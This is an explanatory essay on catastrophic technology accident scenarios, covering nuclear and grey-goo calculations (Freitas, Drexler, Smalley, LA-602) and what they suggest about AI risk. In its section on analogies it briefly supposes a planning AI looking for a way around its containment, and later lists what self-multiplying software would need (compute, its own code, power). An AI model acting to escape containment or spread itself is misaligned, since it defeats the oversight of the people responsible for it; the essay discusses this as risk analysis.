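# Catastrophic technological accident scenarios and what they show about AI risk

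## What an accident scenario is and when it can be a precedent for AI

A catastrophic accident scenario is an account of how a technology could do enormous harm that nobody intended. Some describe real events, such as nuclear reactor meltdowns and escapes of dangerous microbes from laboratories. Others describe events that people feared but that never happened. Physicists have asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and whether a particle collider could create something that destroys the Earth. Another such scenario is grey goo, in which self-copying machines too small to see consume the living world.

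Researchers who study AI risk often look to accident scenarios from other technologies for guidance, because no AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe. But a reactor, a bacterium and a chatbot have little in common physically, and people who agree on every fact about the Chernobyl disaster can still disagree about whether those facts are relevant to AI.

### Accident, misuse and structure

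In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added structural risk to the two categories that most analysts of AI risk were using, accident and misuse. An accident is unintended harm arising from the design, operation or failure of a technology. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm, as when a fraudster fakes a realistic video of a person to trick that person's colleagues.

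Structural risk is harm that arises from how a technology changes incentives and power, without a single fault or culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a set of mostly defensive decisions into a world war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. A more careful engineer makes an accident less likely, and stopping a criminal prevents misuse, but changing one person's behaviour leaves a structural risk roughly the same.

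Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that the word "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable, when the developers may have known about the danger and failed to take it seriously enough. In the comments, Rohin Shah disagreed, pointing out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes added that the presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned lots of blame. The replies seem right about ordinary usage, since people call a disaster an accident when nobody intended it, even if someone was reckless. Krueger also had a larger, separate complaint, that accident and misuse together leave out much of the danger.

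A global catastrophe is an event that causes deaths or damage on a world scale. The term has no natural cut-off, and whether an event will kill a million people is a very different forecasting question from whether it will kill a billion. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

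### Where the comparison with AI came from

The survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists writers from every decade since the 1910s who worried that self-replicating machines might get out of control or even displace biological life. An influential pairing of this fear with AI appeared in 1986 in *Engines of Creation*, where the engineer K. Eric Drexler set out his vision of nanotechnology. Drexler (2006) reissued the book as *Engines of Creation 2.0*. Its eleventh chapter opens by calling replicating assemblers and thinking machines "basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

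In the book, an assembler is a hypothetical molecular machine that builds things by putting atoms in place, and a replicating assembler can also copy itself. Drexler argued that evolution has confined living things to what DNA, RNA and ribosomes (the cell's protein factories) can make. Assemblers could make all of that and more, so machines built with them could outcompete organisms, much as early transistor computers outperformed the most advanced vacuum-tube ones. He made the same argument about minds. Brains stay as genes made them while hardware keeps improving, and AI systems working together could out-think whole societies. They might, "depending on their natures and their goals", gather enough knowledge and power to displace people.

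Both threats involved competitive superiority, but Drexler drew different conclusions about them. He wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents" with replicators, but that people must find ways to live with thinking machines and make them "law-abiding citizens". Success at preventing a replicator accident would not show that anyone could live alongside thinking machines indefinitely. In the same chapter he also warns that states could misuse both technologies, in the sense above, by building arsenals very quickly or by watching and controlling whole populations.

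Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, returned to Drexler's book after more than ten years and judged the dangers greater than Drexler had. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines share the danger of self-replication, since one robot can become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He also worried about access. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to require large-scale programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put both accidents and abuses within the reach of small groups.

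Joy, who had spent much of his career on computer networks, feared self-replication in the physical world, but he regarded programs that multiply out of control as a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. Today's AI systems are software, so his replication argument applies to them only if software that copies itself can do serious damage outside the computer. An analogy with nanomachines cannot settle whether it can.

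### Five questions to put to every case

A precedent is an earlier case that is similar enough to AI in a specific way to support a conclusion about AI. Anyone who cites a precedent has to say what the similarity is, because the same case can be a good precedent for how institutions behave but a bad one for how harm spreads.

Joy's essay, for example, uses the atomic bomb as a precedent for human behaviour. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, began from the fear that Hitler might get one first, but it continued after Germany's defeat. Joy attributes this mostly to momentum, since the first test was nearly at hand. He rejects the bomb as a precedent for how a dangerous technology spreads, because uranium and plutonium have to be mined and refined, while ideas can be copied freely. His precedent for stopping is biological weapons. The United States gave these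 up unilaterally, reasoning that they would take enormous effort to create and that rogue states or terrorists could then easily duplicate them.

Even the lesson about behaviour can be disputed. Joy quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no to dropping the bomb. A chapter of *The Invisible Future* that discusses Joy's essay notes that Albert Einstein urged the American government to be watchful as early as 1939, and that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the work on the bomb, warned of its dangers after the war. So if the nuclear case shows a failure, the cause was not a lack of warnings from people who understood the technology.

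Five questions help to pin down what a given case can support:

1. **Did it happen?** A real accident is evidence of what machines and people do. A feared one is evidence only of how people reasoned about it.
2. **Is the mechanism like that of AI?** The likeness might lie in self-copying, or in behaviour that the builders did not foresee.
3. **Could the harm be worldwide and irreversible?** Most accidents stay local, and most damage allows some repair.
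4. **Could anyone calculate the risk beforehand?** Known physical laws sometimes give an answer. Where they do not, people have to fall back on judgement.
5. **Did anyone have a motive to go on regardless?** Money, rivalry, curiosity and war have all supplied one.

In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the project.

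The crash did happen and involved an AI system, so the resemblance is very close. It killed one person, so it is not evidence about worldwide or irreversible damage. The odds could not have been calculated in advance from physical laws, because they depended on what a group of engineers decided under pressure. There was a clear motive to continue. The crash is therefore a fair precedent for how competition weakens safety measures, but not for an AI catastrophe. It was also an accident with a structural cause, so it falls under more than one heading.

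### The dispute over analogies

People argue most about the comparison with nuclear technology. In 2019 Bill Gates likened AI to nuclear technology, calling both promising and dangerous, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international regulator on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites both examples but rejects the comparison. In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly look to the atomic age for lessons about superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field.

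*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, because some failures of either would be irreversible and affect the whole world. Both can also be used for good or harm. For example, an AI model that helps design drugs could also help design a pathogen. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) goes further and concludes that the risk of AI is essentially like the risk of any powerful technology. If that is right, we can learn something about AI risk from almost any well-documented technological accident.

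Critics object to the comparison for several reasons, which do not all weaken the same conclusions. For example, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts that the nuclear case offers some lessons, but finds the differences more significant because AI development spans tens of firms and countries. It recommends studying attempts to control cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons instead. This objection applies to the nuclear analogy in particular, and hardly to analogies in general.

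A related objection is that AI lacks a physical bottleneck. Makrehchi notes that fission needs rare materials and complex plants, while an AI model spreads cheaply once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. He concludes that arms-control-style treaties may be too slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that non-proliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. However, the objection applies more to copying a finished model than to building a new one at the frontier. Makrehchi also observes that computing power, energy and data still limit what developers can build, and that production stays concentrated among a few developers even as use spreads.

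Both objections are strong reasons not to apply nuclear controls to AI, but much weaker reasons not to draw lessons from nuclear history. For example, whether operators hide their mistakes has little to do with whether their technology needs uranium.

Other critics think that the dramatic comparisons start from the wrong kind of technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their makers did not want) as separate problems, and favour resilience over drastic intervention. They compare AI to electricity and object to treating it as "a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). This is also an argument by analogy, but with a less dangerous technology. They also say that their view describes the median outcome,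 whereas a catastrophe is by nature an extreme one. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply written a year later, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Makrehchi tries to combine the two positions, treating AI as governable in its typical effects and dangerous at the extreme. He counts nuclear weapons among the shocks that societies have absorbed through deterrence and treaties. This is true so far, but it cannot show that deterrence and treaties will keep working.

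People also disagree about how quickly AI would cause harm. *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, calls it misleadingly simple to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It proposes a comparison with nuclear winter instead, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. It warns against all-or-nothing thinking, which drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race.

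Past accidents are weakest as precedents for AI systems that pursue goals. An AI system that can plan might look for a way around its containment, which an overheating reactor does not do. Makrehchi lists agents that plan, act and coordinate in open environments among the reasons to expect a break with the past. Such a system need not be malicious. Eden holds that the danger lies in indifference, where a system harms people while pursuing some aim because nothing in the aim protects them. That harm would still be an accident, since no person wanted it, but its cause could adapt to countermeasures. Among the older cases, only those involving living things are similar. Joy mentions bacteria that became resistant to antibiotics and mosquitoes that became resistant to DDT, but these adapted over generations by natural selection, without planning.

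There are several kinds of evidence about accident scenarios. Calculation from known physical laws can sometimes rule a disaster out, or at least put limits on it, as with atomic bombs, colliders and self-replicating nanomachines. People rely on expert judgement when there is no data, as with recombinant DNA (genetic material that biologists splice together from different organisms) and mirror bacteria (hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses). The record of reactor accidents, laboratory escapes and nuclear false alarms shows what people and organisations actually did when something went wrong. Tests of AI systems, and incidents outside the laboratory, provide direct evidence about AI, but the harms they involve are far smaller than a catastrophe. Risk analysts also rank the scenarios against each other, but these rankings are only as reliable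 as the calculations, judgements and records behind them.

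## Calculations about runaway self-replicating nanomachines

Molecular manufacturing is a proposal to build products by guiding molecules into place with machines too small to see. Supporters trace the idea to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, who imagined factories that build smaller factories and eventually machines that work with atomic precision. Nobody has built such a machine, so to judge whether grey goo could happen, people have had to assume a design and work out what it could do within the laws of physics and chemistry.

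The wish for machines that copy themselves came from the slowness of a single assembler. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an assembler that places a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Chris Phoenix, then research director at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, noted in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) that a single nanoscale fabricator cannot build large products. Useful output requires an enormous number of machines, and the obvious way to get them is to have the machines make more machines.

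### The arithmetic of doubling

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler estimated how quickly an assembler could copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes the example at length. Drexler's assembler is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A tape carries the instructions, and conveyors bring in molecules for energy and building material. He estimated that a version able to copy itself, with several arms and a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

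A machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds makes 36 copies in ten hours. Because each copy also makes copies at that rate, the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, by the end of the ten hours.

A replicator with a billion atoms weighs about 10 gigadaltons (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg), according to a *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* entry on a later Drexler design, so 69 billion of them would weigh only about a milligram. But another 30 doublings, which take a little over eight hours, would bring them to a ton. Growth like this is very hard to notice until shortly before the total mass becomes enormous.

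Drexler imagined his self-replicating machine floating in a bottle of chemicals. He calculated that if the machines kept doubling, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but he noted that the chemicals would run out long before then. Doubling stops when the raw material runs out. In the grey goo scenario the raw material is the living world, so the danger depends on whether machines could turn living matter into copies of themselves, and how quickly.

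### Freitas's estimate for the living world

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) responded to the debate around Bill Joy's essay of the same year. Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, called it a first effort at a quantitative answer. "Ecophagy" is his word for the eating of the environment.

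Freitas first considered what the machines could use for material and energy. Ordinary rock contains very little carbon and almost no usable energy. Living matter has plenty of both, which makes it an unusually good feedstock for machines made mostly of diamond-like carbon.

Freitas then estimated the size of the smallest machine that could copy itself. Two of Drexler's molecular arms would need about 4 million atoms each, not counting a base, a power supply and controls. Including a simple onboard computer, his minimum was about 70 million atoms, or roughly 1 gigadalton (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg). This is about the weight of the smallest cell that biologists think could live independently. An arm that makes a million placements per second could assemble a copy in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. Arms that move a hundred times faster would cut the copying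 time to one second, but they would run hot and make more errors, and Freitas thought this speed was probably unachievable.

Ecological estimates put the carbon in living things at about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg. Living things are about 23% carbon by weight, so all life on Earth, the replicators' food supply, weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. Because the replicators would be made mainly of carbon, Freitas took 23% of that total, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, as the most they could ever weigh.

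Dividing the final mass by the mass of one machine gives about 7 × 10³², or roughly 2¹⁰⁹, so a population starting from one machine would have to double 109 times. At 100 seconds per doubling, that takes 10,900 seconds, or about three hours. Freitas calculates 7,600 seconds because he assumes that each part starts working as soon as it is finished, before the rest of the machine is complete. The population then grows by a factor of 2.718 every 100 seconds, and 76 such steps are enough. He rounds the answer to about 10,000 seconds in his conclusions.

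The calculated time depends much more on how fast the replicators copy themselves than on how much biomass there is. If the biomass estimate were ten times too low, the replicators would need three or four more doublings, which would add less than six minutes. Using Drexler's copying time of 1,000 seconds instead of Freitas's 100 raises the total from three hours to thirty. Nobody can measure the copying time, because no such machine exists.

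The process is also slowed by the time replicators need to reach new material to consume. Freitas assumed that they would drift at about the speed of the wind, 10 metres per second. From a single starting point, they would take about a month to cover the globe. From 10,000 evenly spaced points, they would take six hours, and from a million, forty minutes. Freitas described aircraft scattering the machines like leaflets over a city in wartime.

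So the three-hour figure describes an attack. A laboratory accident would start in one place and be subject to the one-month limit, unless the machines could fly much faster than the wind, which Freitas thought possible only for very sophisticated ones. He also thought that machines able to eat the biosphere were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because someone would have to work on them for a long time or deliberately set out to create artificial life.

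Scarce ingredients could slow copying further. The published designs contain far more sulphur than living things do, and Freitas calculated that waiting for enough of it could make copying take up to 41 times as long, or about five days instead of three hours. A designer who wanted speed would presumably look for a design with less sulphur.

### The heat limit

The most important limit in Freitas's paper is heat. Replicators release energy as they take molecules apart and build new ones, and if too many work at the same time, they warm the planet. Above water's boiling point, living tissue boils and the replicators lose the water-based chemistry they may need to digest it. At even higher temperatures, the tissue burns.

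The calculation treats the Earth as a warm ball that receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. Hotter objects radiate more, in proportion to the fourth power of their temperature. Freitas asked how long the last doubling would have to take for the planet to stay at or below a chosen temperature T, in kelvin:

time for the last doubling = heat released ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

The first term in the brackets is the power, in watts, that the Earth radiates at temperature T, and the second is the sunlight it absorbs. The difference is the extra heat the planet can shed. In this simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, sunlight alone holds the Earth at 281 K. At 285 K, four degrees warmer, the planet can shed about 10¹⁶ watts more.

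For the heat released, Freitas used Drexler's estimate that this sort of chemistry gives off about 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of product. For the whole biosphere that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules. Dividing by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which is the twenty months in his summary. Here are his results for three temperatures and two levels of efficiency, converted from seconds:

| Temperature of the Earth | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
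|---|---|---|
| 285 K (about 4°C of warming) | about 20 months | about 14 hours |
| 300 K | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

The right-hand column uses Drexler's theoretical figure for nearly reversible chemistry, which wastes very little energy. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it, and he noted that plants, after eons of evolution, still need about 38 MJ to fix a kilogram of carbon. Assuming 100 MJ/kg is therefore reasonable for early machines, but this is an engineering estimate, and the result is directly proportional to it.

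Even at 100 MJ/kg, the twenty-month estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude. It covers only the last doubling, and by Freitas's own rule the slowed doublings before it would together take about as long. But the heat calculation also assumes that all 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter becomes machines, although the earlier carbon limit allows less than a quarter of that. Using the smaller mass would shorten the time by a factor of about four.

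The heat limit also applies only near the end of replication. In an example that allows the Earth to warm to 300 K, heat starts to matter when the replicators weigh about 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001% of the mass of all life. A single machine could reach that mass in about 95 doublings, which take less than three hours if wind and the supply of ingredients cause no delay. The remaining 17 doublings take seven months.

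### Would early detection be enough?

Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined could be detected early with monitoring in place. Fast replicators would give off enough heat to be detected. Replicators slow enough to stay cool would need many years to do their damage, during which people could find them by taking samples, and new plant growth might replace some of the losses. He recommended continuous infrared surveillance by satellite, a long-term research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on artificial life experiments in non-biological hardware, with an exemption for computer simulations.

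Freitas's own "grey dust" scenario makes this sound optimistic. In it, replicators float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. He calculated that they could block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days, roughly when instruments measuring the sun's brightness would detect the change, and all of it after 2.0 days, about three and a half hours later. He thought that more sensitive dust monitors could give an earlier warning, and noted that growth slows once the machines shade each other. He proposed releasing defensive nanorobots, 88 kg from each of a million sites, carrying a net fine enough to filter the whole atmosphere. The defenders would need to have already mastered nanotechnology and put these robots in place.

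The programmer Hal Finney objected to this dependence on advanced defences. Freitas had also described a system able to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an online discussion list, Finney (2000) argued that such a system would be one of the last things nanotechnology produced, and that grey goo could come much earlier.

Finney then used Freitas's heat calculation to argue against him. If someone spread the seeds as dust over many months, billions of colonies could start growing at the same time without any one of them forming an obvious hot spot. At 300 K, Freitas's 5 × 10¹⁰ kg of replicators give off 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. Finney worked out that 4°C of warming requires only about a tenth of this power, and that reaching the boiling point of water requires about seven times this power. Lethal heat therefore takes about 70 times as much power as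 detectable warming. The replicators would close that gap in six to seven doublings, or ten to twelve minutes at 100 seconds each. Everything would then be dead, even if the replicators took another three weeks to finish consuming it.

Finney's rounding favored the defenders. Freitas's formula gives a factor of about 40 and between five and six doublings. But both men treated the Earth as if it would reach its new temperature at once, when heating it would take time. By Freitas's figure for the heat capacity of living matter, replicators at that power would need well over an hour to bring it to the boil, and much longer to heat the air and the sea. This delay helps the defenders a little, but it does not restore the twenty months, which apply only if the replicators replicate slowly enough to stay cool.

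A few days later, on another list, Peter McCluskey's *New paper on Grey Goo problem* (2000) questioned whether replicators needed to produce that much heat, since they could kill living things without converting them into machinery. A replicator could turn 10% of the local biomass into copies and store the other 90% in a "stomach" for later. Destruction would then spread about ten times faster than the heat limit suggests, and McCluskey saw no reason to think this was the most dangerous strategy. He suggested calculating the limit from the least energy needed to disable living matter. He also doubted that detection was the hard part, because in many cases people detect wildfires, invasions and AIDS early enough and still suffer badly from them.

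McCluskey's objection seems to me the more damaging of the two,

 because it applies to accidents as well as attacks. Finney's scenario needs somebody to spread the seeds around the world in secret. A leak from one laboratory would more likely produce a single intense hot spot, which is what Freitas's satellites would be good at finding. But if killing takes much less energy than conversion, even that hot spot could be cooler and faster-moving than he assumed.

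### What a runaway replicator would need

All of these calculations assume that somebody has built a self-replicating machine that can get its materials and energy from the natural environment. In their 2004 paper "Safe exponential manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody would need to build one. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, reproduces the abstract in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004).

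By then Drexler had given up the free-floating assembler as a method of manufacturing. He explained that his early work had started from biology, where everything that builds also reproduces, and that the engineering had since moved away from that model. The assembler's replacement was the nanofactory, a box about the size of a desktop appliance in which fixed machines pass parts along conveyors. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a 1992 version in which small organic molecules enter in solution and pass through ten stages, with larger machines joining larger parts at each stage. The factory makes an object of about a kilogram in about an hour.

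The two kinds of machine have very different requirements:

| | Free-ranging replicator | Nanofactory |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Must reach new food when the old runs out | Stays where people put it |
| Raw material | Must digest wood, leaves, flesh and whatever else it meets | Takes in a prepared feedstock |
| Instructions | Must carry a full description of itself, and copy that too | Gets them from its operators |
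| Power | Must extract it from food or sunlight | Draws it from an outside supply |

A runaway requires every ability in the left-hand column of the table. A replicator that can do everything except digest wood is harmless in a forest. The nanofactory has none of these abilities, and its parts can do even less on their own. Foresight's release compares a machine taken out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. Phoenix and Drexler add that such a system need not be able to mutate, in which case it would not evolve the missing abilities as a microbe might.

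A nanofactory can still make another nanofactory, and Phoenix designed his 2003 version to do this. He told the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy that a factory able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month (Open Philanthropy, 2014). That is thirty doublings, the same arithmetic as in Drexler's bottle. But the factories multiply only while people supply them with feedstock.

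Engineers can call a system "autoproductive" if it can be used to make a copy of itself but cannot do so alone. For example, a blacksmith can use a hammer, tongs and anvil to make another set, but the tools do nothing on their own. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces that build more arms, going from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. The arms need ready-made parts, outside power and a constant stream of control signals, and the doubling stops if any of these is cut off. Exponential growth therefore does not imply independence from people, and grey goo requires both.

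In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had crowded out more serious questions, when systems that do not replicate were simpler and more efficient anyway. This is a good argument against stumbling into grey goo on the way to cheap manufacturing. Phoenix also told Open Philanthropy that making grey goo would serve no practical purpose. Neither point makes it impossible. The 2004 abstract concedes that advanced nanotechnology could be used to build a dangerous replicator, "with great difficulty and little incentive", and calls for a ban on anything resembling one, although it describes weapons as the greater danger.

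### The dispute over whether it is possible

Richard Smalley thought self-replicating nanomachines could never exist. He was a leading supporter of nanotechnology research and had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He gave two objections in "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots" (*Scientific American*, 2001). The first was "fat fingers". To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control many atoms at once, and so many manipulators would not fit in a space a few atoms wide. The second was "sticky fingers". Because a manipulator is itself made of atoms, the atom it carries may bond to it and not come off.

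Drexler replied to Smalley in an open letter, and the two debated in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler said that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, where they would react through ordinary chemistry. Fingers can't be necessary, because enzymes and ribosomes already build complicated molecules without them.

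Smalley accepted the example but drew a different conclusion. He wrote that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. He argued that an assembler that works like an enzyme would share the weaknesses of living things, while one that works without water would depend on a vast area of chemistry that nobody has mastered. He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

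Drexler answered by describing a nanofactory in which conveyors would hold molecules in place and keep unwanted ones away, which should prevent most side reactions. It would use no enzymes or roaming robots. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but seldom the intended one, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would be reliable.

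Smalley and Drexler were partly arguing about different machines. Smalley kept asking about the self-replicating robot of *Engines of Creation*, while Drexler defended the factory described in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. In a later conversation recorded in Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler stressed the distinction between the two books' proposals. Neither man could point to a working device or a decisive experiment. Drexler relied on theoretical analysis that he said had survived a decade of scrutiny. Smalley treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work, which does not follow, because a machine may be possible even if its inventor cannot yet say how to build it.

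In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle object that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" are problems for mechanical chemistry, not for self-replication. That seems correct, since bacteria replicate. If Smalley was right, the diamond-like omnivore is not a danger and most of the numbers in Freitas's paper do not apply, but replicators that use the chemistry of life could still be dangerous.

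Official opinion in Britain was closer to Smalley's. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports on a workshop held with the Royal Academy of Engineering, where many participants thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. They worried more that existing nanoparticles might harm people's health. The Royal Society's full report, in July 2004, took the more cautious position that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators, who could accept this without deciding whether the chemistry would work.

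These verdicts are more than twenty years old and cannot replace an assessment of the field in 2025 or 2026. In an undated overview, Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible, how anyone would develop it, or when, if ever, that might happen.

### How far calculation can go without a machine

Drexler compared his theoretical studies to the work on spaceflight before Sputnik and to the calculations about nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. Those are fair examples of people reasoning correctly about machines that did not exist yet. But engineers have also done calculations for plenty of machines that never worked, and a comparison with only the successes makes theory look more reliable than it is.

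Freitas's paper makes two kinds of claim that deserve different amounts of trust. The physics of heat applies to any replicator, whatever its design, and 5 × 10²³ joules of heat cannot leave the Earth in three hours without cooking it. But the figures of 100 seconds, 70 million atoms and 100 MJ/kg come from proposed designs, mostly Drexler's. If those designs are wrong, nobody will ever build the machine that the calculation assumes, even though the calculation itself is correct.

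Calculations like these are better at ruling scenarios out than at showing that they will happen. Freitas showed that replicators built with foreseeable chemistry could not turn the whole living world into copies of themselves in an afternoon. That did not establish that people would be safe, because Finney and McCluskey changed the replicators' strategy and found that the same physics allowed a much quicker disaster. Excluding every version of grey goo would require a limit that holds for all strategies, such as the minimum energy needed to kill. The 109 doublings describe how growth would proceed if it started, but none of the arithmetic gives the probability that anyone will start it.

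Very little of the physics applies to AI. Copying a program does not consume biomass, so the limits from carbon, sulphur and waste heat are no use for estimating how fast software could spread. The list of requirements is much more relevant. A program that multiplies without human help also has to find somewhere to run, obtain its own code and maintain its power supply, and people can test an AI system for each of these abilities without a theory of the whole process.

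## Calculations about atomic bombs and particle colliders

The grey goo calculations assume a self-copying machine that nobody has built. Physicists who worried about atomic bombs and particle colliders had more to base their calculations on, because their devices existed or soon would, and experiments had tested their theories about colliding nuclei. They concluded that neither device would destroy the world. Other people then asked how much to trust such calculations.

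### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, Edward Teller and other American physicists were studying whether a fission explosion could set off a larger explosion in heavy hydrogen, the idea behind the later hydrogen bomb. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Teller noticed either kind of bomb would produce temperatures never before reached on Earth. At those temperatures, nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea might fuse and release more heat. If that heat made neighbouring nuclei fuse as well, the reaction could spread around the world. A single secret test by either Germany or the United States might be enough to start it.

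Oppenheimer informed his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller also took the problem to Hans Bethe, the head of the project's theoretical division and an authority on fusion. The physicists immediately did further calculations, which convinced everyone, including Teller, that a runaway explosion was impossible and had seemed possible only because Teller's first assumptions were so cautious.

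German physicists had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could keep a fission reaction under control with absolute certainty. Heisenberg gave him no final answer.

### The energy balance in LA-602

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the American argument in Los Alamos report LA-602 in 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

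A fire spreads only if the burning part produces heat faster than it loses it. The three physicists applied this test to very hot air. Oxygen nuclei are much more stable than nitrogen nuclei, so they concentrated on collisions between two nitrogen nuclei, which produce heat at this rate:

energy gained per nucleus per second = ½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, v is the speed at which the nuclei approach each other, and σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another. The factor of ½ avoids counting each collision twice. One fusion reaction releases 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy suited to single nuclei).

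Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so the physicists set it equal to the area of the nuclei, 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, as if every collision caused a reaction. Wherever else they lacked data, they also chose the more dangerous assumption. At a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees, the formula gives a gain of about 1.3 million MeV per nucleus per second.

Energy is lost because fast nuclei share it with the electrons around them, which heat up and radiate when they pass close to a nucleus. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating more air. The physicists found that radiation losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions", according to the abstract reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

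They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It falls quickly as the temperature rises, and near 10 MeV the losses are only around twice the gains, but they did not think a bomb could get the air that hot. Particles from a fusion reaction fly a long way through air before they give up their energy, so a small hot spot would cool at once. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take all the energy from about 1,500 tonnes of completely fissioned bomb material, and the physicists expected at most 1% of a bomb's energy to be available to heat the air. By Ord's figures, the American uranium bomb needed about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains only about 70 kg of the isotope that explodes.

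A hydrogen bomb worried them more, because less of its energy escapes as radiation inside the bomb. But they also found that in a big enough volume of hot air, the radiation collides with hot electrons on its way out and carries off extra energy, which would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

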